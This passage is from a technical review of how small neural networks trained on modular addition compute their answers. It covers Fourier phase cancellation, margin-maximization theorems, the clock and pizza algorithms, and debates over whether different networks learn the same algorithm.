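Now take g neurons with the same frequency and the same value of α²β, and add their contributions. The cosine that marks the correct answer appears g times. The other two cancel if

Σ exp(2iφ) = 0 and Σ exp(4iφ) = 0,

where both sums run over the g neurons. In geometric terms, put a point on the unit circle at twice each neuron's phase, and the points must balance around the centre. The same must hold at four times each phase. (The paper by He and colleagues prints the sum inside the exponential, where it could never give zero, and αβ² in place of α²β. An online write-up by He and colleagues has the correct form of the phase condition.)

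What remains for each frequency is

gα²β cos²(ω(a−b)/2) cos ω(a+b−c).

Since cos² x = ½(1 + cos 2x), this equals

gα²β [½ cos ω(a+b−c) + ¼ cos ω(2a−c) + ¼ cos ω(2b−c)].

The last step is to add up all (p − 1)/2 frequencies. As in the expansion of a one-hot vector, each of the three cosines then turns into a spike at one candidate, and the logit of c becomes

½ gα²β [−1 + (p/2)·1(c = a+b) + (p/4)·1(c = 2a) + (p/4)·1(c = 2b)],

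where 1(…) equals 1 if the equation in the brackets holds modulo p, and 0 if not. The logits have a peak at the correct answer and two peaks half as high, measured from the background, at 2a and 2b. The margin is gα²βp/8 for every pair with a ≠ b. When a = b, all three peaks fall on the same candidate and the margin is four times as large.

The false peaks come from sharing the input weights. In the table of nine waves, the waves in 2a − c and 2b − c have leftover phases φ − φ′ and φ′ − φ. If the two inputs have separate random phases, these leftover phases vary from neuron to neuron. If φ′ = φ, they are zero in every neuron, so the two waves add up just as the wanted one does. Gromov found that the output of a network with separate weights, trained modulo 97, had a single series of peaks, at a + b, whereas the formula with random phases left faint extra peaks for 2a, 2b and a − b.

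### A nine-neuron network for p = 7

For p = 7 there are three frequencies. Three neurons per frequency are enough, with phases 0, 120 and 240 degrees (0, 2π/3 and 4π/3) and α = β = 1. Doubling the phases gives 0, 240 and 480 degrees, and 480 is the same angle as 120, so the three points on the unit circle still sum to zero. Multiplying the original phases by four gives 0, 120 and 240 degrees again, after removing full turns.

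Take a = 2 and b = 4. At k = 1, the three neurons receive inputs of −1.123, 0.093 and 1.030, which they square to 1.262, 0.009 and 1.062. Their output weights for c = 6 are 0.623, −0.989 and 0.365. Multiplying and adding gives 1.166, exactly 3 cos² ω, as the formula requires. Repeating this for every frequency and candidate gives:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
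| 6 | 1.166 | 0.149 | 2.435 | 3.75 |
| 1 and 4 | −0.260 | −0.134 | 1.518 | 1.125 |
| 0 and 5 | 0.727 | −0.033 | −2.194 | −1.5 |
| 2 and 3 | −1.051 | 0.093 | −0.542 | −1.5 |

The correct answer, 6, has the highest total. The false peaks are at 2a = 4 and at 2b = 8, which is 1 modulo 7. This pattern of three peaks appears only when the columns are added. At k = 1, for example, 0 and 5 come second, while 4 and 1 score below zero.

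With these weights, the network assigns a probability of about 0.86 to the correct answer. Doubling every weight multiplies all the logits by eight, because each contribution contains the product of two input weights and one output weight. The false peaks remain, but the margin grows from 2.625 to 21, so the probability of a wrong answer falls to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹.

Four neurons per frequency, with phases evenly spaced at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, don't cancel the last unwanted wave, because multiplying any of these phases by four gives a whole number of turns. With these phases, the output weights are all plus or minus cos ωc, which has the same value at c and −c, so the network would give 6 and 1 the same logit.

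### What networks trained with p = 23 look like

He and colleagues took the Fourier transform of each neuron's weights in their main trained network, which has 512 ReLU neurons, and compared the results with the conditions in the calculation. Each neuron had one dominant frequency, and cosine curves fitted its weights almost perfectly. When they plotted ψ against 2φ, the points for all 512 neurons lay on the diagonal. All 11 frequencies occurred, with an average of about 47 neurons each. Among neurons with the same frequency, the phases were close to uniform around the circle, since the averages of the cosine and sine of φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ were all near zero. The amplitudes varied little between neurons.

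These are the conditions for the three peaks, except that the network used ReLU and the calculation needs squaring. To find out how much this matters, He and colleagues kept the trained weights as they were and replaced ReLU by other functions:

| Function used after training | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (unchanged) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 100% |
| absolute value | 0.000 | 100% |
| x² | 0.000 | 100% |
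| x⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% |
| x⁸ | 0.051 | 100% |
| eˣ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 100% |
| log(1 + e²ˣ) | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 100% |
| x | 4.246 | 4.1% |
| x³ | 3.891 | 3.6% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 4.3% and a loss of 3.14. With x and x³, the network is no more accurate than guessing, and its loss is higher because it makes confident errors.

The functions that fail are odd, meaning that σ(−x) = −σ(x). In a group with evenly spread phases, nearly every neuron has a partner of the same frequency whose input phase φ differs by half a turn. This difference reverses the sign of both input waves, so the two neurons receive opposite inputs. The output phase 2φ differs by a full turn, so their output weights are identical. If σ is odd, their outputs therefore cancel for every pair of inputs. If σ is even, meaning that σ(−x) = σ(x), their outputs are equal and add up.

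Any function is the sum of an even and an odd part, and only the even part contributes to the output. ReLU(x) is ½x + ½|x|, so its even part is half the absolute value. Neither eˣ nor log(1 + e²ˣ) is an even function, but their even parts are cosh x and log(2 cosh x). The weights can therefore work with functions that aren't even, as long as their even part is substantial.

The row for x² matters most for the calculation because it describes trained weights in a network to which the squaring formula applies. In the online write-up by He and colleagues, a plot of the logits with squaring also shows the predicted false peaks, about half as high as the correct one. The test is less informative about ReLU. The same weights work with either function, but the absolute value is not a square, and the formula does not give the ReLU network's exact logits. Training with squaring from the start, however,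 gives worse results. He and colleagues report that it is often unstable because a few neurons with well-placed initial phases outgrow the others, which breaks the condition of equal amplitudes.

Gromov had only numerical evidence that his weights work with ReLU. They reached 100% accuracy, but at a greater width than with squaring. With GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, they reached it only at a very large width. Wang and colleagues have since proved that, for an odd prime p, a ReLU network with Gromov's weights gives the correct answer with a probability that tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows. Their proof uses independent random phases and holds for any non-zero frequencies chosen in advance. For networks of fixed size, Yip and colleagues treat the sum over ReLU neurons as an approximation to an integral.

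### Why a large margin requires single frequencies

Neither calculation explains why a network should use waves, since a lookup table also gives perfect accuracy. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) builds such a table from neurons that square their input, with two neurons for each pair of numbers (a, b). One neuron squares the sum of two indicators, "the first number is a" and "the second number is b". The other squares their difference, and subtracting its output from the first neuron's leaves a value that is nonzero only for that pair. Each list of weights has one nonzero entry, so every frequency is equally strong in every neuron. This network needs 2p² neurons, or 98 for p = 7.

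Morwani and colleagues proved that such a network cannot have the largest possible margin for the total size of its weights. A network's margin is the smallest margin over all pairs of inputs. Larger weights increase the margin, so the proof holds their total size fixed. They measure this size with the L₂,₃ norm, which cubes the length of each neuron's full list of 3p weights, adds the cubes, and takes the cube root.

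Their theorem applies to networks with squaring neurons, separate weights for the two inputs and at least 4(p − 1) neurons, evaluated on all p² pairs for a prime p > 2. The largest possible margin for a network of size 1 is then

√(2/27) / (√p (p − 1)),

and any network that reaches it has two properties:

- In every active neuron, all three lists of weights are cosine waves with the same frequency and amplitude, and ψ = φ + φ′.
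- Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 occurs in at least one neuron.

For p = 113 the largest margin is about 0.00023. The lookup table, scaled to size 1, has a margin of about 0.00003, smaller by a factor of 7.6.

The proof begins with an easier quantity, the average margin over all pairs and all wrong answers. Suppose a neuron's weights contain every frequency, with input amplitudes α_k and α′_k and output amplitude β_k. Its contribution to the average margin is

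p/(2(p − 1)) · Σ_k α_k α′_k β_k cos(φ_k + φ′_k − ψ_k).

The phases do not affect the size of the weights, so the best choice makes every cosine equal to 1, which happens when ψ = φ + φ′. Let x_k = α_k² + α′_k² + β_k² be the part of the neuron's squared length that goes to frequency k. The product of the three amplitudes is at most (x_k/3)^(3/2), with equality when they are all the same. Because the exponent is above 1, a neuron of fixed size contributes most when all its weight is at a single frequency. For a squared length of 1, the sum of x_k^(3/2) is then 1, compared with 2 × (½)^(3/2) ≈ 0.71 when the squared length is divided equally between two frequencies.

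A good average does not guarantee a good worst case, so Morwani and colleagues construct a network in which the two are equal. In this network, cos ω(a+b−c) is expanded into four products, cos ωa cos ωb cos ωc and three others with sines in place of two of the cosines. Two neurons can compute each product exactly, since (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy. The network therefore needs eight neurons per frequency, or 4(p − 1) in all. The unwanted waves cancel completely, so all wrong answers get equal logits, without the false peaks at 2a and 2b.

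The second property follows from this equality. In every network with the largest margin, the logits consist of a spike at c = a + b plus a part that does not depend on c. The spike contains all frequencies equally, and a neuron with one frequency can contribute only that frequency, so the network needs at least one neuron for each frequency.

To connect the theorem with training, Morwani and colleagues use an earlier result that, as the penalty on the weights shrinks to zero, the margin of the network with the lowest penalised cross-entropy loss approaches the largest possible margin. This does not guarantee that gradient descent finds that network, but when they trained 500 neurons on addition modulo 71, with squaring as the activation function and a small L₂,₃ penalty, the margin approached the theoretical maximum. In nearly every neuron, one frequency held almost all of the squared strength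 of the input weights. With ReLU and an ordinary penalty on squared weights, the dominant frequency held only around 90%. Both networks used all 35 frequencies about equally often.

The choice of penalty matters because, with a squaring activation, a neuron's output grows as the cube of its weights. The L₂,₃ norm gives one large neuron the same penalty as several small ones that together produce the same output, so it does not discourage the network from spreading its weights over all the frequencies. Ordinary weight decay penalises the square of each weight. Two neurons with weight vectors of length 1 therefore receive the same penalty as one of length √2, but the single neuron produces about 1.4 times their combined output. Weight decay thus favours fewer, larger neurons, and the theorem does not cover it.

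The requirement on width matters too. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, shows that for any prime p ≥ 5, a single ReLU neuron trained by gradient flow need not end on one frequency. In his example, the neuron is active for only one pair of inputs. Training lowers the neuron's input on that pair to zero, and the weights can then stop changing with their strength spread equally over all frequencies. This happens for a range of initial weights, so it has a positive probability under random initialisation. It does not contradict the result of Morwani and colleagues, which assumes a much wider network.

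### Networks with only a few frequencies

The three-peak formula and the maximum-margin theorem describe networks that use every frequency, but Nanda and colleagues' main transformer used only five of 56.

Part of the calculation still holds with fewer frequencies. If the unwanted waves cancel within each group, a frequency contributes gα²β cos²(ω(a−b)/2) cos ω(a+b−c). When p is an odd prime, the squared factor is never zero, so a single frequency is enough in principle, but the margin now depends on a − b. In the nine-neuron example, the three neurons with k = 2 would still give 6 the highest score on their own, but by a margin of 0.06 instead of 2.625. With a single frequency and p = 113, the squared factor drops to about 0.0002 for the least favourable pairs (a, b), and it multiplies a margin that is already small.

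He and colleagues measured the benefit of more frequencies on idealised networks with p = 23 and fixed amplitudes. They report an average loss of 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four, 3 × 10⁻⁸ with eight and 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all eleven, and describe each network as having 128 neurons. But for one frequency, the formula gives a loss of 0.55 with 128 neurons and 1.64 with roughly 12, the number each frequency has in the full network. The comparison therefore appears to have kept the number of neurons per frequency constant, so part of the improvement came from adding neurons. The ranking would hardly change, since 0.55 is still far above 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. In a companion test with all frequencies, confining the phases to a fifth of the circle raised the loss to 4.82, which is worse than guessing.

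Trained networks also need fewer neurons than exact cancellation requires. Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Symmetry without a manifold*, trained networks like Gromov's on half of the pairs, for eight values of p from 23 to 113 and widths from 8 to 128. Eight neurons per frequency would mean 88 neurons for p = 23 and 448 for p = 113. At p = 23, accuracy on unseen pairs passed 90% at a width of about 34, and the width needed fell as p grew. At p = 113, the loss on unseen pairs levelled off at about 3 × 10⁻⁵ within the tested widths. Unwanted waves evidently do not have to vanish, as long as they stay smaller than the margin. Kam and colleagues also show that four frequencies can be enough to bring the loss to zero.

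The number of frequencies depends on the training method as well as the task. *Grokking Can Be Steered* compares a standard network with one whose learning rule evens out how much credit each neuron receives. Both networks relied on their strongest frequencies, but the modified network spread its reliance over more of them.

The formula therefore does not prove that a particular trained network with few frequencies is correct. The leftover sums of exp(2iφ) and exp(4iφ) are small but not zero, the amplitudes differ, the weights contain traces of other frequencies, and the network uses ReLU instead of squaring. Each of these adds an error to the logits, and the margin varies with a − b and may be very small for some pairs. A proof would have to bound the total error for that network's weights and show that it stays below the margin on every pair. For a transformer, it would also have to account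 for attention.

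## Whether different networks learn the same algorithm

Nanda and colleagues analyzed one transformer in detail and checked similar ones less thoroughly. Researchers have since trained thousands of networks on modular addition, with varied designs and settings, to see whether they all calculate the same way, but they disagree about the answer. Zhong and colleagues concluded in 2023 that a small change to a transformer can make it learn a different algorithm. In 2025, a team that included Gavin McCracken and Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja replied that these algorithms are versions of the same one.

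### The pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59. Model B has ordinary attention, while Model A has constant attention, so each of its heads always gives the two inputs equal weight. Before the hidden layer, Model A can therefore only add the vector it looks up for a to the vector it looks up for b. It still learned the task, although it cannot use attention to multiply waves in a by waves in b, which the clock algorithm relies on in Zhong and colleagues' account.

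Their explanation starts, like the clock, with a and b as points on a circle at the angles ωa and ωb. The network then averages the two points. By the rules for adding cosines and sines, the midpoint is

cos(ω(a−b)/2) · (cos(ω(a+b)/2), sin(ω(a+b)/2)).

The midpoint of the two input points lies on a line through the centre of the circle, at half the angle of the sum. All pairs with the same sum modulo p share this line, though some of their midpoints fall on opposite sides of the centre. The lines for different sums divide the disc into thin slices, which give the pizza algorithm its name.

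Next, the network doubles the midpoint's angle to get ω(a+b). The result is the same whichever side of the centre the midpoint is on, because doubling turns a half-turn difference into a full turn. For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1, the midpoint is at 231.4 degrees, 0.90 from the centre. Doubling gives 462.9 degrees, or 102.9 after subtracting a full turn, which is the angle of 2. For 5 + 1, the two points are nearly opposite, so the midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre, at 334.3 degrees. Doubling still gives the angle of 6, but the signal is four times weaker.

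ReLU neurons can double an angle approximately. Two of them form an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t,

with an error of at most 0.17. Applied to the coordinates of the midpoint, this gives roughly |cos(ω(a−b)/2)| cos ω(a+b). The same calculation along axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. The output weights then combine the two with cos ωc and sin ωc:

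logit[c] ≈ |cos(ω(a−b)/2)| cos ω(a+b−c).

The clock's logit is just the second factor. The first factor weakens the signal when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle. For p = 59 and k = 1, the first factor falls to 0.027 when a and b differ by 29 or 30.

Zhong and colleagues prove that adding the inputs makes the factor cos(ω(a−b)/2) unavoidable. Any weighted sum of cos ωa, sin ωa, cos ωb and sin ωb with the same weights for a and b equals this factor times a function of a + b. The logits of He and colleagues' squaring network contain the square of this factor, so they resemble the pizza's logits more than the clock's.

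Trained networks use many more neurons for the doubling than this recipe needs. In one network without attention, Zhong and colleagues found 44 neurons serving a single circle. They calculated the neurons' weighted sum numerically, and it closely follows 8 cos(2t + 2), where t is the midpoint's angle. Yip and colleagues raise the same black-box objection to the evidence for doubling that they raise to Nanda and colleagues' account.

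### How a pizza network covers its weak spots

Zhong and colleagues tested the formula on one circle at a time by replacing the embedding with two of its principal components, the directions along which the embedded numbers vary most. For each of Model A's three main circles, the pizza formula explained about 99.2% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75.5%. With only one circle, Model A got 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of a − b. Model B's accuracy with one circle did not depend on a − b.

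Extra frequencies in a pizza network therefore compensate for one another's weaknesses as well as widening the margin, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on the others. Model A's three main circles together reached 99.7% accuracy.

Model A also had three weaker circles, each at twice the frequency of a main one. On such a circle the midpoint is

cos ω(a−b) · (cos ω(a+b), sin ω(a+b)),

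which has the right angle without any doubling. The network uses it with a minus sign, so its contribution to the logit is −cos ω(a−b) cos ω(a+b−c). This supports the correct answer most strongly when ω(a−b) is half a turn, exactly where the main circle fails. When a and b are close together, it counts against the correct answer. Zhong and colleagues call these circles accompanying pizzas. On their own they reached only 16.7% accuracy, and the finished Model A hardly needs them, but they may matter more earlier. In a constant-attention network saved after 600 epochs, removing one lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%.

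### Two measures for sorting networks

Zhong and colleagues wanted to classify networks automatically, and defined two measures for the purpose.

Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the two embedded inputs. For the clock at one frequency, the gradient with respect to a's point has angle ω(c−b), and the gradient with respect to b's point has angle ω(c−a). These angles differ by ω(a−b), so the cosine similarity of the gradients averages about zero over all pairs of inputs. The pizza's logit depends only on the sum of the two points, so its gradients are identical and their similarity is 1. Zhong and colleagues averaged the similarity over 100 random choices of a, b and c.

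Distance irrelevance is the standard deviation of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the logit's standard deviation over all pairs. It is 0 if the logit depends only on a − b.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The second measure is undefined for an ideal clock, where every correct logit is the same and the ratio would be zero divided by zero. In a real network, a high value reflects leftover variation, such as the dependence on a + b that Zhong and colleagues unexpectedly found in Model B's isolated circles. They treat values from 0 to 0.4 as typical of the pizza and higher values as typical of the clock, although they used 0.6 when they drew the boundary between the two.

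### Attention, width and mixed cases

To test what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues blended the two kinds of attention by replacing each attention matrix M with rM + (1 − r)J. Here J has 1 in every entry, and r, the attention rate, runs from 0 (Model A) to 1 (Model B). Networks with a low attention rate mostly learned the pizza algorithm, and those with a high rate mostly learned the clock algorithm. The attention rate at which networks switched from pizza to clock rose roughly in line with their width.

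Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes a hidden layer more capable but helps attention less, because attention still gives each token a single number as its weight. They tested the trend beyond their original range by training transformers of width 1,024 with ordinary attention. After several attempts, they got one that qualifies as a pizza algorithm on both measures, with a gradient symmetricity of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. Constant attention therefore makes the pizza algorithm likely but is not required for it.

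The change between the clock and the pizza is continuous, and some networks fall in between. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these intermediate networks run the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. A network can also change type during training. In one network with ordinary attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early and then gradually faded.

These results describe a minority of the trained networks. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy passed the test for circular embeddings, which requires the first four principal components to be almost pure waves. The share was 9.95% with two layers, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four. Zhong and colleagues plotted the principal components of networks that failed and saw lines and looping three-dimensional curves. They left these networks for later study.

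McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, offer an explanation for the curves. In a network trained modulo 91, two principal components with the same frequency traced a circle, and two with different frequencies traced a loop. But the test for circular embeddings is applied to each component separately, so pairing cannot be the only reason networks fail it. A network whose components each mix several frequencies of similar strength would also fail, and it might still be using ordinary waves.

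### The approximate remainder theorem

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza use the same scheme, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, the remainders of a number after division by 7 and by 13 determine its value modulo 91, because 91 = 7 × 13 and the two factors share no divisor greater than 1. Take 50 + 51 modulo 91. Modulo 7 the inputs are 1 and 2, so the answer has remainder 3. Modulo 13 they are 11 and 12, so the answer has remainder 10. Of the numbers from 0 to 90, thirteen have remainder 3 modulo 7 and seven have remainder 10 modulo 13, but only 10 has both.

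Waves can also single out the correct answer. With p = 91, a wave of frequency 13 repeats every 7 numbers, so it has the same value at all candidates with the same remainder modulo 7. A wave of frequency 7 repeats every 13 numbers. The sum of cos ω(a+b−c) over these two frequencies is 2 only at the correct answer. The next-highest totals, 1.89, are at the candidates 14 places away in either direction.

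A set of numbers with the same remainder is called a coset. A prime modulus has no divisors to produce such sets, so McCracken and colleagues replace them with approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle of a given frequency. The correct answer to 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. These are the candidates within a quarter turn of it:

| Frequency | Candidates near the correct answer |
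|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| k = 2 | 2, 5, 6 |
| k = 3 | 0, 2, 4 |

Each frequency narrows the answer to three candidates, and only 2 appears in every row. A network adds the cosines and picks the candidate with the highest total instead of strictly intersecting the sets, so the scheme is approximate. In this description, a clock and a pizza differ only in how they produce the cosine for each frequency.

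How many frequencies does the scheme need? McCracken and colleagues assume that a network uses m frequencies chosen at random, all with equal height. They derive that, with probability at least ρ, the correct answer beats every wrong one by more than δm if

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For ρ = ½ and δ ≈ 0.156, the condition reduces to m > ln p. This lower bound is 4.1 for p = 59, 4.7 for p = 113 and 8.5 for p = 4,999. Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which uses five frequencies at p = 113, fits the bound well.

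McCracken and colleagues state this as a theorem, but the derivation is heuristic. It replaces 1 − cos x with x²/2, which overstates the gap between the right answer and a wrong one, and it estimates a probability from volumes. The result also gives the number of frequencies that is enough for a good margin, not the number that training will produce.

Their experiments address the second point. They covered networks with one to four hidden layers, both with attention (constant and ordinary) and without it:

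| Question | Networks tested | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| How does the number of frequencies grow with p? | networks without attention at 21 moduli from 3 to 4,999, transformers at 16 moduli from 7 to 4,013 | a logarithmic curve fits closely |
| Does one wave fit each neuron's input? | 500 per setting, for three designs and four widths, p = 59 | in the vast majority of neurons, and better in wider networks |
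| Do networks favour frequencies that share a factor with the modulus? | 5,000 networks, p = 66 | yes |
| The same question | 100,000 random starts each for p = 89 and p = 91 | no, all frequencies are about equally common |

McCracken and colleagues had expected networks with composite moduli to learn the exact remainder theorem. They changed their minds after the results for p = 91, where neurons with frequencies such as 7 and 13 looked no different from the rest. The preference at p = 66 is hard to reconcile with this, because it suggests that some networks do use exact remainders when possible.

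They also trained networks from ten random starts for each of many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, then replaced the neurons' inputs with fitted waves. For a large share of the combinations, all ten networks kept 100% accuracy. In the first hidden layer, the fit needed only a single wave in a plus a single wave in b, but in the later layers of transformers it also needed waves in a + b.

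The same experiments help explain why some networks in the literature use all frequencies and others use only a few. With one-hot inputs and a single hidden layer, networks learned about p/2 frequencies, as Gromov's did. Adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduced the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why these changes have that effect.

### Comparing groups of neurons as surfaces

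Later in 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues compared networks in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* by grouping all the neurons in a layer that share a frequency. For each of the p² pairs (a, b), they recorded the input to every neuron in the group. Each pair then becomes a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and the points together form a surface.

The shape of the surface in the first layer depends on the phases. If a neuron's two input waves have the same phase φ, its input is

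cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ) = (cos ωa + cos ωb) cos φ − (sin ωa + sin ωb) sin φ.

Only the two quantities in brackets depend on the inputs, so all the points lie in a plane and fill a disc. This is the disc of pizza midpoints at twice the size. If the two phases φ and φ′ vary independently, the four quantities cos ωa, sin ωa, cos ωb and sin ωb remain separate, so the points lie on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, in four dimensions. In the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, the points would form a circle, because attention would already have computed cos ω(a+b) and sin ω(a+b).

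Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested four designs at p = 59. Two were transformers, one with constant attention and one with ordinary attention. The other two had no attention. One added the two embeddings, and the other concatenated them into one longer vector. They also examined Zhong and colleagues' original Models A and B. In both models, and in the network that adds, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in a group of neurons. The supposed clock therefore had a pizza disc in its first layer. In the network that concatenates, four dimensions each accounted for about 25% of the variance, as expected for a torus.

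For the statistical comparison they used 703 trained networks (703 of each design, according to the paper's appendix). They recorded the pair (a, b) that activates each neuron most strongly, which lies on the diagonal a = b if the phases match. They then measured how far the designs differ using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that is zero when the two are identical. They also calculated Zhong and colleagues' two measures again, this time using every combination of a, b and c for the gradients. The distances can be compared within a column but not between columns:

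| Designs compared | Strongest activation | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Constant attention and adding | 0.097 | 1.28 | 0.77 |
| Ordinary attention and concatenating | 0.172 | 1.26 | 1.11 |

The two kinds of attention are the closest pair in each column. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that they are very close under all the measures and implement the same algorithm. The numbers support a weaker conclusion, because all the differences are statistically significant, and the paper labels the distance between the two transformers in gradient symmetricity "extremely strong". The two populations differ on average, although the measures do not sort every network into the right one.

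Their appendix also gives a reason for the difference. In transformers with ordinary attention, some first-layer neurons receive a wave in a + b on top of the plain sum of waves, so attention does multiply the inputs a little. Training may also contribute to the difference. Zhong and colleagues used AdamW with a weight decay of 2, whereas Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used Adam with much weaker penalties, so the two teams sampled different populations of networks.

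The networks that concatenate their inputs score like clocks on Zhong and colleagues' measures, although they have no attention. Their neurons have separate phases for a and b, so the terms that depend on a − b can cancel, as they do in Gromov's construction, leaving only cos ω(a+b−c). Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues therefore interpret the measures as tests of whether the two phases match.

To follow the shapes through deeper networks, the researchers counted holes. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and an enclosed cavity. Across 100 random starts for each design and depth, the first layer usually formed a disc in the two transformers and in the network that adds, and a torus in the network that concatenates. Later layers formed a disc or a circle, and the logits approximated a circle. The software can miss a small hole, and every apparent disc in the logits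 that they checked by hand was a ring whose hole it had missed.

### Recurrent networks

All the networks so far receive a and b at the same time. A recurrent network reads them one after the other and carries a hidden state from each step to the next. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Akshay Rangamani trained one with a hidden state of 256 numbers to read "a", "b" and "=" and output the sum modulo 113. Training used 30% of the pairs, and the loss on the rest fell to almost zero after about 4,000 epochs.

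Six frequencies dominate the embedding, hidden states and output weights: 6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54. The network kept 100% accuracy with 12 singular directions each in the embedding, input weights and output weights, two for each frequency. The matrix that carries the state from one step to the next needed 32. When Rangamani kept only the other directions, accuracy fell to 0.885%, the rate for guessing.

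Removing any single frequency from the output weights left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. Removing several had a much larger effect:

| Frequencies removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 47 and 29 | 100% |
| 47, 29 and 54 | 87.3% |
| 47, 29, 54 and 6 | 28.3% |
| 47, 29, 54, 6 and 15 | 6.2% |
| all six | 0.885% |

The network therefore has more frequencies than it needs. Other runs, trained on 30% to 70% of the pairs, had six to eight frequencies and always twice as many directions.

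Rangamani concludes that the network uses the clock algorithm. The main evidence is that the final state, read along the output directions, matches a combination of cos ω(a+b) and sin ω(a+b) with a relative error between 0.3% and 1.7%, so any factor that depends on a − b can have only a small effect. This match does not show how the hidden state multiplies the waves. The network's activation function, tanh, is odd, and He and colleagues found that odd functions fail in a two-layer network. Rangamani's network may avoid this failure because "=" adds a constant to each neuron's input, which would be enough to break the symmetry. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) extends the comparison to longer sequences, where the network's design affects how efficiently it learns the task.

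### Facts and levels of description

Part of the dispute is factual, and later work corrects Zhong and colleagues on where the clock's multiplication happens. They placed it in the attention heads, but their own Model B passes a disc to its hidden layer, so most of the multiplication must happen in the neurons. The correction affects Nanda and colleagues less, because they found that attention formed products at only two of their network's five frequencies. They fitted the neurons' outputs with products of waves, whereas McCracken and colleagues fitted the neurons' inputs with sums of waves. Both can be right about the same network, because ReLU turns a sum of waves into a curve that contains their products. Consistent with this, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, find pizza-like neurons in the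 first layer of both kinds of transformer and clock-like terms in later layers and the logits.

Networks do differ measurably in whether the signal weakens with a − b. If a network followed the pizza formula exactly, cos ω(a+b) could explain at most 8/π², or 81%, of the variance in the corresponding part of its output. Nanda and colleagues measured 93% to 98% in their transformer, while Model A falls below the 81% limit. Many networks lie between the two extremes, so "clock" and "pizza" are better understood as the ends of a range than as two separate kinds of network.

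The remaining disagreement is about what counts as the same algorithm. Zhong and colleagues count two algorithms as different if they need different operations, here multiplication and absolute value. McCracken and colleagues treat the clock and the pizza as one algorithm, comparing them to two versions of a standard search procedure that store their data in a linked list and a queue. Their definition is very broad. They acknowledge that every neuron with a wave-shaped response activates on an approximate coset, so once the waves have been found, the coset description adds little that could turn out to be false. Their experiments do support a falsifiable claim, that single-frequency neurons and a logarithmic number of frequencies appear across many network designs.

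Computer science has no agreed rule for deciding when two programs implement the same algorithm. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no relation between programs captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* calls the choice of relation subjective. A rule based only on outputs would treat every network that adds correctly, and even a lookup table, as the same algorithm, while a rule requiring identical code would separate nearly all of them. A 2025 paper with the same main title as Blass and colleagues' proposes a distance between programs instead of a yes-or-no answer.

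Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, give a practical version for neural networks. They make variants of each network by changing parts that do not affect its answers, then test whether internal activity differs more between two networks than between a network and its own variants. On a task of recognising permutations, they compared four methods based on sorting and two based on counting. Different sorting methods had an average similarity of 0.43, compared with 0.01 between sorting and counting methods. Applying this test to clocks and pizzas would measure how similar they are, but someone would still have to choose the level of detail for the comparison.

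The right level of description depends on what one wants to predict. McCracken and colleagues' scheme is enough to estimate how many frequencies a network will use, but not to predict which sums it will get wrong if some of those frequencies are removed. These errors cluster at particular values of a − b in a pizza network but not in a clock network.

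## Rival explanations of the same networks, and proofs that test them

The dispute over clocks and pizzas began with networks that differed in their attention. A sharper disagreement arose over networks that shared a design and were all trained to compose permutations. One team concluded that these networks multiply matrices, another that they sort permutations into sets. Both teams had good fits and successful ablations, so such evidence could not settle the question. A third team then asked how much of a network's accuracy they could prove using each explanation.

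### Permutations, groups and representations

A permutation rearranges a fixed set of objects. Five objects have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 permutations, and applying two in a row gives another permutation. Here ab means applying b first and then a. The order usually matters. If a swaps places 1 and 2 and b swaps places 2 and 3, then ab moves the object in place 3 to place 1, but ba moves it to place 2.

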